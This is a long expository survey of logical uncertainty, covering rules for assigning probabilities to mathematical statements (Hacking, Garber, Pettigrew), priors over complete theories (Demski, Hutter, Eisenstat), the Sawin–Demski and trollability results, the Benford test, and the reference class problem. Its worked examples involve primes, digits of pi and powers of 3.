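In 2018, Sinan Dogramaci raised the worry that a rule requiring certainty only of what holds in all of a person's own worlds might be vacuous, because any sentence could be false in one of somebody's worlds. Pettigrew replies that the rule may still require a particular person to be certain of a sentence, even if there is no sentence of which it requires everyone to be certain. He has derived "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p" many times in his logic classes, so he has ruled out the worlds where it fails and must give it probability 1. This answers the objection for reasoning a person has finished, but the rule requires nothing of her about the result of a calculation she has not yet done. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019),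 in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask what remains of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent prices if each agent determines which possibilities count.

Hacking's rule concerns beliefs at one time, and Pettigrew adds a rule for changing them. The reasoner must be able to represent her probabilities as weights on her personally possible worlds. When she rules some worlds out, she rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Suppose she knows that C is "A or B" and has Pr(A) = 1/4, Pr(B) = 2/3 and Pr(C) = 3/4. The world in which A and B are both true must have weight 1/6. If she uses a truth table to rule that world out, her new probabilities for A, B and C are 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10.

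In that example the three probabilities determine the weights, but often they do not. In the eight-world case, A, B and C can each have probability 1/2 in more than one way. One way is to give weight 1/2 to the world where only B is false and 1/2 to the world where only B is true. Learning that C is "A or B" then excludes the second world, so A becomes certain. Another way is to give weight 1/2 to the world where only A is false and 1/2 to the world where only A is true. The same discovery then makes A certainly false. Pettigrew's rule allows both changes, although the starting probabilities and the discovery are identical.

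### An implication as a sentence to be learned

Garber came to logical learning through a puzzle Clark Glymour had raised about scientific evidence. Bayesians hold that evidence E supports a hypothesis H if Pr(H given E), which is Pr(H and E)/Pr(E), exceeds Pr(H). In 1915 Einstein argued for his new field equations by showing that they explained a peculiarity in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known of the peculiarity for more than half a century, so its probability was 1. But if Pr(E) = 1, then Pr(H given E) = Pr(H), so on the Bayesian account old evidence can never support a new theory.

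Garber answers that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that H implies E. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he formulated the equations. The implication needs its own probability, because learning it can't be modeled as ruling out "H and not-E", which already had probability 0 once E was certain.

Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), describes how Garber provides one. He starts with a language of elementary sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not". For any sentences A and B of this language, he adds a new elementary sentence, written A ⊢ B and read as "A implies B". The probability axioms treat it as a single unit with no internal structure, so nothing forces its probability to be 0 or 1. Garber adds one condition to connect the new sentence with its intended meaning:

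Pr(A and B and A ⊢ B) = Pr(A and A ⊢ B).

A reasoner who is certain of A and of A ⊢ B must be certain of B. When she finds a proof of B from A, she learns A ⊢ B as she would learn an observation, by conditioning her other probabilities on it.

Suppose E is certain and the reasoner has these weights:

| Possibility | Weights of one reasoner | Weights of another |
|---|---|---|
| H is true and H ⊢ E is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
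| H is true and H ⊢ E is false | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| H is false and H ⊢ E is true | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| H is false and H ⊢ E is false | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Both reasoners start with Pr(H) = 0.3, and both satisfy Garber's condition. After they prove that H implies E, one raises the probability of H to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, while the other lowers it to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Garber's construction allows Einstein's discovery to support his theory, but whether it does depends on the initial weights, which the construction barely restricts. Eells remarks that it allows any "sprinkling of numbers" between 0 and 1 over the elementary sentences.

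Eells accepts the general strategy but considers Garber's development of it inadequate. The condition on ⊢ is also weak because, as Garber noted, it would still hold if A ⊢ B meant "A and B". Treating an implication as an unanalysed unit also protects the reasoner from certain loss only while nobody bets on what the implication means. If she sells a ticket that pays $1 if "H implies E" is true for 40 cents to someone who has already derived E from H, she is certain to lose 60 cents.

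Later philosophers tried to strengthen the link between discovering an explanation and becoming more confident in the theory. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, published solutions in 2015 that also cover cases where H makes E likely without implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these solutions are either unsound or insufficiently motivated.

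### The cost of thinking

Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability, pointed out in 1967 that someone offered a bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

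Following a suggestion of Hacking's, Pettigrew uses a theorem that Good published in 1967 to account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Suppose a person will face a decision and can first obtain some information and update on it. If obtaining the information uses no resources, then by her current probabilities it never makes the expected result of the decision worse, and it makes that result better if the information might change her choice. If obtaining it does use resources, she should get it if the expected improvement is worth more than those resources.

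Suppose someone can buy a ticket for $3 that pays $10 if 1,000,001 is prime. She gives this a probability of 0.27, so she values the ticket at $2.70 and refuses it. But she could first settle the question by testing the remaining primes below 1,000 as divisors. If the number turned out to be prime, she would buy the ticket and gain $7. Otherwise she would still refuse. The calculation is therefore worth 0.27 × $7, or $1.89, to her, and she should do it if she would accept less than that for the work.

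This answers the obvious worry that Hacking's approach excuses people who never bother to reason. We can criticise someone for not knowing a simple logical truth when they could have worked it out with almost no effort. The same ignorance may be reasonable in a first-year student who would find the derivation hard. Pettigrew also recovers logical omniscience as a standard for ideal agents. If thinking takes them no effort, they should work out every logical truth, but gathering every empirical fact may still take more effort than it is worth.

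However, the value of the calculation depends on the probability the reasoner starts with. Someone who gave "1,000,001 is prime" a probability of 0.01 would value the same calculation at 7 cents, and might rationally skip it. Good's theorem does not show that she should have started at 0.27. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper also object that Hacking's account does not describe what people with limited abilities can and cannot infer. Pettigrew accepts that he has no model of how reasoning rules out worlds, and suggests that Bjerring and Skipper's model could be used.

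Haim Gaifman, whose work on coherent probabilities dates from the 1960s, addressed limited reasoning in 2004. He restricts the sentences and inferences available to the reasoner and requires coherence only within those limits. For example, the reasoner's sentences might include the results of dividing 1,000,001 by the primes up to 97 but nothing about 101. The reasoner may then give "1,000,001 is prime" a positive probability, but not after the sentence 101 × 9,901 = 1,000,001 is added.

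Seidenfeld and colleagues find rules of this kind, including Garber's, still too strict. Garber's reasoner may be ignorant of implications in arithmetic but must recognise every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", however long the sentence. The truths that a real reasoner misses need not be exactly those outside some restricted logic. Seidenfeld and colleagues also object that these proposals include no decision theory to show how the agent should act on the modified probabilities.

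### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, whose 2012 paper *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* examined mathematical uncertainty, keep the ordinary standard of coherence and measure how far a reasoner falls short of it. Rounding probabilities to ten decimal places or to two may make them incoherent, but the faults are not equally serious. Their *rate of incoherence* divides the amount an opponent is guaranteed to win by a measure of the size of the bets. For a single bet on a settled sentence, measured by its stake, the rate is the distance between the price and the truth value. Pricing "1,000,001 is prime" at 0.27 gives a rate of 0.27, because the sentence is false and its correct price is 0.

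An incoherent bettor can price new bets without increasing her rate of guaranteed loss. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur and a bookmaker sells $1 tickets on them at prices of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These prices sum to 0.9, so a customer can buy all three tickets for 90 cents and collect $1. The customer then asks for a bet on the third outcome against the first, with a refund if the second occurs. The usual formula for conditional probability gives a price of 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. A theorem by Seidenfeld and colleagues implies that any price between about 0.57 and 0.71, including this one, leaves the bookmaker no worse off. A bettor therefore has reason to follow the ordinary rules of updating even when her existing prices are incoherent.

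They apply this to the digits of pi. A random point in a circle falls inside an inscribed square with probability 2/π. A statistician who knows pi only to 3.14159 cannot tell whether 0.63662 is a good price for a bet on the square, because the answer depends on the next digit. She can learn more by random sampling. In their example, an assistant draws 10^16 points, of which a fraction 0.63661977236 fall in the square. Starting from a uniform distribution over the possible fractions, the statistician concludes with probability above 0.999 that the true fraction lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. That range implies that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2, which is correct.

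Good had suggested making such an inference coherent by having the assistant hide from the statistician that the region is an inscribed square, so that she has an ordinary unknown fraction to estimate. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that she would first have to state exactly what she knows about pi so that the assistant could construct a suitable substitute question. In their own approach the assistant hides nothing, and her starting distribution is incoherent because 2/π is a constant. They prove that with more draws her beliefs concentrate on the right value and the rate of incoherence tends to 0.

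The rate is less useful as a guide before the answer is known. For 1,000,001, trial division up to 97 raises a sensible bettor's probability that the number is prime from 0.27 to about 0.6. The rate rises by the same amount, although she has made no mistake and has learned more about the number. She cannot observe this increase, because calculating the rate requires knowing whether the number is prime.

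All these repairs explain why someone who has tried only 2, 3 and 5 as divisors may give "1,000,001 is prime" a probability other than 0, but they equally allow 0.9 or 0.001. The figure of 0.27 came from counting primes among similar numbers, which none of the repairs requires.

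## Choosing a complete theory at random, and updating on proofs

The rules of Hacking, Garber and Pettigrew exclude some combinations of probabilities but do not determine a reasoner's *prior*, the probabilities she holds before seeing any evidence. A coherent prior is equivalent to a probability distribution over completions, so one way to specify a prior is to describe a random process that builds a completion.

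### Drawing sentences one at a time

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), proposes such a process:

1. Give every sentence S a positive weight μ(S), so that the weights sum to 1 and shorter sentences tend to have larger ones. Demski does this by generating sentences symbol by symbol at random, which makes long sentences rare.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights. Keep it if it is consistent with all the sentences kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
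3. Repeat for ever. The probability of S is the chance that the process eventually keeps it.

Demski starts with no axioms. Starting with the axioms of PA instead produces a random completion of PA.

Suppose A and B are independent facts and only five sentences can come up: A and B with weight 0.30 each, not-A and not-B with weight 0.15 each, and "A implies B" with weight 0.10. The chance that A ends up in the theory depends on which sentence comes first.

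| First sentence drawn | Chance | Chance that the theory then includes A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30/0.45 = 2/3 |
| not-A | 0.15 | 0 |
| not-B | 0.15 | 0.30/0.55 = 6/11 |
| A implies B | 0.10 | 5/9 |

In the second row, only A and not-A can still affect the answer, and A is twice as likely to come up first. In the fourth row, "A implies B" also counts against A, because together with not-B it implies not-A. Multiplying each chance in the second column by the one beside it and adding the results gives Pr(A) = 0.637. A sentence's probability can be very different from its weight. For example, "A implies B" has weight 0.10 but probability 0.836, because most of the possible theories imply it and the process then keeps it whenever it comes up.

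Demski proves that the resulting probabilities are coherent, which follows because the process produces a completion. It never keeps a contradiction, and for every sentence S it must eventually keep either S or not-S, because a consistent set of sentences cannot rule out both.

No program can carry out the second step exactly, because it requires knowing whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation generates sample theories and stops each one when it contains A or not-A. After drawing each sentence, the program searches for a contradiction for a limited time and removes the sentence if it finds one. The time limit increases with each new sample. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so samples with hidden contradictions become rarer, and the share of samples that contain A tends to Pr(A). The prior is therefore limit-computable. At any finite stage, the program treats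 a theorem whose proof is too long to find like a sentence with no proof.

Demski acknowledges that his prior does not learn general laws as one might want. A law's probability need not approach 1 as we check more instances and find no exception. For example, PA proves every instance of Gödel's sentence G, such as "7 does not encode a PA proof of G". In the version that starts from PA, these instances therefore have probability 1 before we check them, so checking them does not change Pr(G), which is less than 1 because not-G may be the first sentence drawn.

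### Letting instances confirm a law

Marcus Hutter and his co-authors designed the prior in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* to learn such laws. A law implies each of its instances, so the usual formula for conditional probability gives

Pr(every number has F, given F(0), …, F(n)) = Pr(every number has F) / Pr(F(0) and … and F(n)).

This tends to 1 exactly when the law has positive probability and the denominator tends to that probability. The second requirement is the Gaifman condition applied to F. For example, suppose the law has probability 0.1, and with the remaining probability of 0.9, an independent fair coin toss decides whether each case is true. After three favourable cases, the law's probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/8), or 0.47, and after ten it is 0.99. Now suppose we move 0.05 of the 0.9 to theories in which F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are all true but the law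 is false. Favourable cases never rule out these theories, so the law's probability never rises above 0.1/0.15, or 2/3.

Hutter and his co-authors construct a prior that meets both requirements. They consider only structures in which, roughly, every element has a name. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one such structure, choose for each sentence a structure in which it is true, and give the i-th chosen structure weight 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights sum to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true, so every sentence on the list has positive probability.

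Under this prior, the probability that all electrons have the same charge can keep rising. But because the prior satisfies the Gaifman condition, adding the axioms of PA gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. This leaves nothing to learn about arithmetic, and no program can approximate the prior.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

In July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski showed that learning general laws is also costly for priors that a program can approximate. Their report, which MIRI released in December 2014, concerns two kinds of sentence. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π₁ sentence, which means that it makes a claim about every number and a finite calculation can check each case. The twin prime conjecture is a Π₂ sentence. It states that for every number there is another number with some property that a finite calculation can check. Consider three conditions on a probability assignment Pr:

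1. A program's successive guesses Prₙ(S) approach Pr(S) for every sentence S.
2. Pr is coherent.
3. Pr(S) = 1 for every true Π₁ sentence S.

Sawin and Demski proved that if Pr accepts all true Π₁ sentences in this way and has certain plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

We can see why by using Gödel's technique to write a sentence L that amounts to "for every m there is an n above m with Prₙ(L) < 0.01". This is a Π₂ sentence about the program's own guesses. Suppose L is false. Then from some m onwards every guess Prₙ(L) is at least 0.01. The sentence stating this is Π₁ and true, so the third condition gives it probability 1. It implies not-L, so coherence gives Pr(L) = 0. The guesses then eventually fall below 0.01, which is a contradiction. So L is true, and its guesses fall below 0.01 infinitely often. Since the guesses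 converge to Pr(L), Pr(L) is at most 0.01.

The same argument works with 10^−1000 in place of 0.01, and L hardly becomes longer, because that number takes only a few more symbols to write. In Demski's prior, by contrast, any sentence consistent with the axioms may be drawn first, so its probability is at least its weight, and short sentences have relatively large weights. His prior meets the first two conditions but not the third, while Hutter's meets the third in arithmetic but not the first. The theorem shows that a limit-computable, coherent predictor cannot both accept every true Π₁ sentence and give every simple Π₂ sentence a reasonable probability. It does not imply that any predictor would give the twin prime conjecture a low probability, since L is an artificial sentence about the predictor itself.

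### Enforcing only some of the constraints

All these priors require full consistency, which a reasoner with limited time cannot check. Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) relaxes this requirement. According to the abstract on MIRI's site, it gives a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. Christiano says the main difficulty is loosening the constraints while still making useful inferences and learning correctly from evidence.

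A reasoner can reduce the computation she needs by enforcing only some of the constraints. A hundred sentences have 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of truth and falsehood, far too many to give each a weight. But they form only 4,950 pairs, and each pair has just four combinations. She could therefore require her probabilities to be coherent only within each pair. This excludes many mistakes, but not all. Suppose she gives A, B and C probability 1/2 each and is certain that any two of them differ in truth value. Each pair is coherent on its own, but the three together are not, because there are only two truth values and at least two of the sentences must share one.

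In a note on work with Christiano from December 2013, Hahn adapts Demski's process to a reasoner who has beliefs only about some set of sentences. The process draws sentences from this set with weights proportional to 2^−length, so each additional character halves a sentence's weight. It skips any sentence that contradicts those already chosen or follows from them, and stops when it would skip every remaining sentence.

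### Conditioning on theorems as they are proved

A reasoner could instead start with a prior that respects only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and learn the rest of mathematics from proofs. A program can compute such a prior, because a truth table reveals every contradiction that depends only on these three words. Each time someone proves a theorem of PA, the reasoner conditions on it, as a Bayesian would on any observation. One might expect her probabilities to converge as she learns more theorems.

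Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) shows that they need not. Someone who chooses which theorems to show her can move her probabilities up and down as much as they like without ever telling her anything false. The simplest version of the result, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, has four premises:

1. A program computes the reasoner's probabilities.
2. They obey the rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not".
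3. They give no theorem of PA probability 0.
4. When she learns a theorem, she conditions on it.

Let x be any sentence to which the reasoner gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The manipulator first finds a theorem t with Pr(t given x) ≤ 1/2, by listing theorems and calculating the reasoner's probability for each given x. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given x, because its negation is a theorem. But no program can separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences in this way. This argument assumes that the program computing Pr returns exact fractions. If it returns only approximations, a similar argument works with 2/3 in place of 1/2.

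The manipulator then shows her a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one, and its proof may have nothing to do with x. Conditioning on it removes only the cases in which x is true and t is false, which made up at least half the probability of x, so the odds of x against not-x fall by at least half. If x started at probability 1/2 and each theorem exactly halves the odds, ten theorems lower its probability to 1/1025.

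The new probabilities still satisfy all the premises, so the manipulator can keep repeating the step. To raise the probability of x, the manipulator finds a theorem t with Pr(t given not-x) ≤ 1/2 and proves "not-x implies t", which at least doubles the odds of x. If PA leaves x undecided, this can continue forever. If PA proves x, the manipulator can still make her almost certain that x is false, as long as nobody has shown her a proof of x.

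The steps resemble a reasonable way to learn. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, which implies the Banach–Tarski theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this consequence implausible may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. The problem is that a computable prior assigns low probability to infinitely many theorems, and every sentence implies all of them.

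One possible reply is that the reasoner should condition on "PA proves t", which is more informative than t. Demski shows that this does not solve the problem, even if the reasoner also knows some of the logic of provability and believes that whatever PA proves is true. The manipulator can then lower the probability of "PA does not refute x". Since x implies this sentence, lowering its probability far enough also lowers that of x. Demski later wrote in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* that the version of provability logic used in this argument was a "highly questionable" model of bounded reasoning. Garrabrant's version of the argument does not depend on that logic.

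Another reply is that a reasoner could take into account how the theorems were selected. If someone draws balls from a pit at random, we can learn about the rest of the pit from the colours we see, but we learn much less if that person is showing us only the blue ones. Similarly, a reasoner who expected to see only theorems that count against x could discount them. Demski had no good model of this in 2016. He was also concerned about reasoners who find their own proofs, since an unfortunate search order could mislead them even if nobody was manipulating them. A reader of his post pointed out that a search that always followed "x implies t" with "not-x implies t" would keep the probability within some range. But the reasoner's beliefs would then depend on a property of the search that has nothing to do with whether x is true.

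### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's way to prevent the manipulation. Eisenstat uses Demski's original process, but checks only for contradictions that a truth table can reveal. He also treats the order of the random sequence as the order in which theorems are proved. If the fifth theorem the reasoner sees proved is t, she conditions on "the fifth sentence in the sequence is t". An ordinary reasoner would condition only on t being somewhere in the sequence.

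Because of this change, the remaining draws restart after every proof with the same weights. If nothing announced so far contradicts x, the next sentence drawn is x with probability at least μ(x). So while x is unsettled, its probability cannot fall below μ(x) and, by the same argument applied to not-x, cannot rise above 1 − μ(not-x). With the weights in the five-sentence example, the probability of A stays between 0.30 and 0.85 until the theorems settle A.

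The probabilities also converge, whatever the order of the proofs. For any undecided sentence x, we can choose a finite collection of sentences large enough that the sentences outside it have a total weight below μ(x)/100. At every stage, the process then has a probability of about 99% or more of settling x before it draws a sentence outside the collection. The sentences in the collection have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so there is a last theorem that rules one of them out. After that, new theorems can barely change the probability of x. Demski shows that the limit depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees. If she sees every theorem of PA, the limit is a distribution over completions of PA and is therefore coherent.

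This protection is weak for most sentences. Commenters on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, note that the weights sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given positive threshold. For example, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. A manipulator may still be able to move the probability of any other sentence from below 0.01 to above 0.99 and back, but not indefinitely. With weights of 2^−length, the lower limit on the probability of a hundred-character sentence is about 10^−30.

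Another drawback is that the reasoner does not learn from the manipulation. However many one-sided theorems she sees, she expects the next one to be an ordinary random draw. She also gives some probability to combinations of sentences that PA refutes, until she sees the relevant theorems. A program can compute her probabilities, but it may take a very long time because the truth table doubles in size with each additional basic sentence.

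### How much depends on the language

A sentence's weight depends on the language we write it in. In the five-sentence example, removing "A implies B" from the list raises Pr(A) from 0.637 to 2/3, although the facts that A and B describe have not changed. If the language had a basic symbol for the opposite of A, and A itself had to be written as a negation, the two weights would swap and Pr(A) would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

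Solomonoff's universal semimeasure also depends on a choice of programming language, but two versions of it differ by at most a constant factor, and enough data will usually make their predictions agree. Proofs likewise bring agreement on sentences that PA proves or refutes, since all of Demski's priors over PA give theorems probability 1. But two reasoners who chose different weights can disagree forever about an undecided sentence such as G, even if both have seen every theorem of PA.

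*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modification by Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant in which the process draws random programs instead of sentences. Each program prints sentences, possibly without end, so a single draw can add an infinite pattern. The probabilities now depend on the programming language. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this prior lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's method on empirical questions, though its proof sketch has an acknowledged gap.

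*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* instead proposes choosing the probabilities that score best in the worst case, as if an adversary picked the completion. Suppose there is a single undecided sentence, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth value the adversary picks. The rule then gives the sentence probability 1/2, because with any other number the adversary would pick the less probable truth value and the score would be lower than at 1/2. The post rates this prior below Demski's.

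The choice of notation can even affect the probabilities assigned to digits of pi that nobody has calculated. Suppose a reasoner applies Hahn's version of the process to the ten sentences "the 10^100th digit of pi is 0", "… is 1" and so on up to 9, knowing only that exactly one is true. The first sentence drawn excludes the other nine, so each sentence's probability is proportional to its weight. In decimal notation the sentences have the same length, and each gets 1/10. But in the formal language of PA, 9 is usually written as 0 with nine successor signs in front of it, and each sign halves the weight. The reasoner would then give the digit 0 a probability of 512/1023, or about one half, and the digit 9 a probability of 1/1023. The process gives her no reason to prefer the decimal answer, although it is the better one, since 0 and 9 are about equally common among the computed digits of pi.

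## Probability as the frequency of truth among similar statements

Hahn's process gave the digits 0 and 9 very different probabilities because it did not account for how often each digit occurs. A frequency definition uses such counts, defining a statement's probability as the share of true statements in its *reference class*, the set of statements similar to it.

Prime numbers are the simplest case. By the prime number theorem, the share of primes among numbers near N is about 1/ln N, or 0.43% for N = 10^100. Someone who learns that a particular number is odd can double this figure, because half of all numbers are even and no even number of that size is prime. A third of odd numbers are divisible by 3, so ruling out divisibility by 3 multiplies the figure by 3/2, and ruling out divisibility by 5 multiplies it by 5/4.

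| What the person knows about a number near 10^100 | Share of such numbers that are prime |
|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.43% |
| It is odd | 0.87% |
| 3 does not divide it either | 1.30% |
| 5 does not divide it either | 1.63% |
| No prime up to 97 divides it | 3.6% |

Whether the number is prime stays the same from row to row, and only the class in which the person can place it changes. These percentages are useful only to someone short of time, since a computer can determine whether a hundred-digit number is prime in under a second. A general definition therefore has to specify how much computation is available, and testing it requires sentences that remain unpredictable within that limit.

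### The Benford test

Garrabrant and colleagues look for such sentences in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, first released as a preprint in 2015. They start from Benford's law. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for the digit 1 and 4.6% for the digit 9.

The powers of 3 provably obey this law. The first digit of 3^k depends only on the fractional part of k × log₁₀(3), and it is 1 when that fractional part is below log₁₀(2), about 0.301. Because log₁₀(3) is irrational, the fractional parts of its multiples spread evenly between 0 and 1. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1.

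A program can multiply out an ordinary power of 3 and read off the digit, so there is no need to guess. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use much larger powers, written with arrows. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3 ↑ 3 = 27. Each additional arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3 ↑↑ 3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and 3 ↑↑↑ 3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. The last digit of this number is easy to find because the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in a cycle of four, and it is 7. But Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit.

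Let 3 ↑ⁿ 3 be the number written with n arrows between the 3s. An algorithm passes the *Benford test* if the probability it gives to "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1" approaches log₁₀(2) as n grows. The algorithm must also run within a time limit, which may be enormous but must stay below what some fixed number of arrows can express. The sequence gains an arrow at every step, so it eventually outgrows any such limit.

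The expected frequency of 0.301 is a conjecture. The theorem about powers of 3 describes the powers as a whole, but the numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3 are an extremely sparse subset that might behave differently. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the conjecture likely but not important, since any other sequence that grows fast enough and obeys Benford's law would work as well. The test also depends on the assumption that no quick method predicts these digits better than the overall frequency does. The familiar answer of 1/10 for a remote digit of pi also relies on an unproven frequency. Yuan notes that nobody has proved that pi is normal in base 10, and normality would imply that all ten digits are equally frequent.

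Counting cases within the sequence would not help in practice, because we can check only the first two, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and neither begins with a 1. The figure of 0.301 comes from the much larger class of all powers of 3.

### Sentences that behave like coin tosses

A programmer could pass the Benford test by writing 0.301 into the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalise it to every sequence whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. They number all the sentences that can be written in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and fix a time limit T(N) for the N-th sentence. A set S of these numbers is an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if it meets three conditions:

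1. ZFC proves or refutes every sentence whose number is in S.
2. Some program recognises, within time T(N), whether N is in S.
3. There is a constant c such that, for every program W that selects sentences from S within the time limit and every m of at least 3, the share of provable sentences among the first m selected differs from p by less than c × k(W) × √(log log m)/√m. Here k(W) is the length of W in bits.

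The third condition means that no quick selection rule can find a part of S with a different long-run frequency. An earlier version of the Benford test shows why this is necessary. In the posts titled *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the n-th sentence concerned the first digit of n ↑ⁿ n. If n is a power of 10, this number is too, so its first digit is 1. A short program can select these cases, where the right probability is 1, although they are too rare to affect the overall frequency. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* later changed the sequence so that a single probability would suit every sentence.

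The error allowed in the third condition comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses strays from its expected value. The factor √(log log m)/√m is about 0.015 after 10,000 cases and 0.0016 after a million. Longer programs are allowed a larger error because there are so many of them, 2^100 at a length of 100 bits, that some would select an unusual run of true sentences by luck. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if independent coin tosses decided the truth values, S would almost surely be an irreducible pattern with probability p. They also show that random tosses would violate any bound that shrank faster, so one cannot require a closer match.

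### How the algorithm finds a frequency

An algorithm passes the *generalised Benford test* if, for every irreducible pattern, the probabilities it gives to the sentences in the pattern approach p. It receives only the number of a sentence, so it has to find the pattern itself. One natural approach copies Solomonoff's method of prediction by weighting programs according to their length, but *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* reports that it fails the original test. The algorithm that succeeds handles the N-th sentence as follows:

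1. It considers every candidate probability P among 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1.
2. It lists the programs of fewer than log N bits that accept N within time T(N). Each of these programs defines a class to which the sentence belongs.
3. For every pair of programs X and Y on the list, it goes through the sentences numbered up to N that both accept, and tries to prove or refute each one within time T(N). It stops at the first one it cannot settle. Let Q be the number of sentences settled and F the share of them that are provable.
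4. It calculates a penalty for P, equal to the length of X or |F − P| × √Q/(length of Y × √(log log Q)), whichever is larger.
5. For each Y, it keeps the smallest penalty that any X gives. The largest of these results is the final penalty for P, and the algorithm returns the P with the smallest final penalty.

X is a proposed reference class, and Y tests whether some part of that class has a different frequency. The penalty includes the length of X because a class containing only the N-th sentence would otherwise pass every test. A program for that class must specify N, which usually takes about log N bits, so its penalty grows without limit as N increases. By contrast, the program that recognises a pattern S has a fixed length.

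Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm passes the test. Let Z be the program that recognises S. If P is close to p, taking Z as X keeps the penalty below a fixed bound for every Y, because the frequency of truth is near p in every quickly selected part of S. If P differs from p by some fixed amount, taking Z as Y eventually pushes the penalty above that bound for every X. If X is long enough, its length alone pushes the penalty above the bound. For each of the finitely many shorter programs, the frequency of truth among the sentences it shares with S is near p, so the penalty grows with Q. For large N the algorithm must therefore return a number close to p.

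The theorem does not bound how large N must be. Suppose X and Y are each 1,000 bits long, so the length of X imposes a minimum penalty of 1,000. A candidate P that is wrong by 0.01 gets a penalty above that minimum only after the algorithm has settled more than 10^16 sentences.

The running time is at most proportional to T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). The factor N⁴ comes from about N candidate probabilities, N choices of X, N choices of Y and N sentences to check. N is the sentence's position in the list, which can be far larger than its length. If a twenty-character sentence stood at position 10^23, N⁴ would be 10^92. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that the algorithm is useless in practice, and present it as proof that the property is achievable. Logical inductors, which are predictors that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit, also learn such frequencies.

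### One statement, many classes

A statement belongs to many classes, and the frequency of truth can differ from one to another. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, call this the individual reference class problem when it concerns a single prediction. In an example they take from legal philosophy, only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid for admission. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person there who is both a Canadian and a former boy scout. The probability that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class.

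The figures imply that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one of them is both a scout and a Canadian. That person can only be Alfred, so the probability that he paid is 1. Anyone who hesitates between the three percentages is logically uncertain, and can resolve that uncertainty by subtraction, without choosing a class.

Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 using the narrowest class for which we have reliable data. For a mathematical statement, the narrowest class contains only the statement itself, so the frequency is 0 or 1, and finding that frequency means solving the problem. Wesley Salmon required instead that no further division of the class should change the frequency. This is also too strict for mathematics, because we can always divide a class into its true and false members. We can avoid this difficulty by considering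 only the divisions that a program can make in the time allowed, which is essentially what the third condition on irreducible patterns does. "The narrowest class that can be recognised in the time allowed" is a rough version of the same idea, but the class must also contain enough settled cases.

This requirement is hard to apply, for example to numbers given by a special formula. The number 1,000,001 is 100³ + 1, and n³ + 1 always factors as (n + 1)(n² − n + 1).

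| Class containing 1,000,001 | Share that is prime |
|---|---|
| Numbers near a million | 7.2% |
| Those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 27% |
| Those with no prime factor up to 97 | 60% |
| Numbers of the form n³ + 1, with n above 1 | 0% |

Someone who did not know the factorisation could still check the 98 smaller numbers in the last class, find that none is prime, and sensibly conclude that 1,000,001 is probably not prime either. The narrow class therefore gives the best answer for this number.

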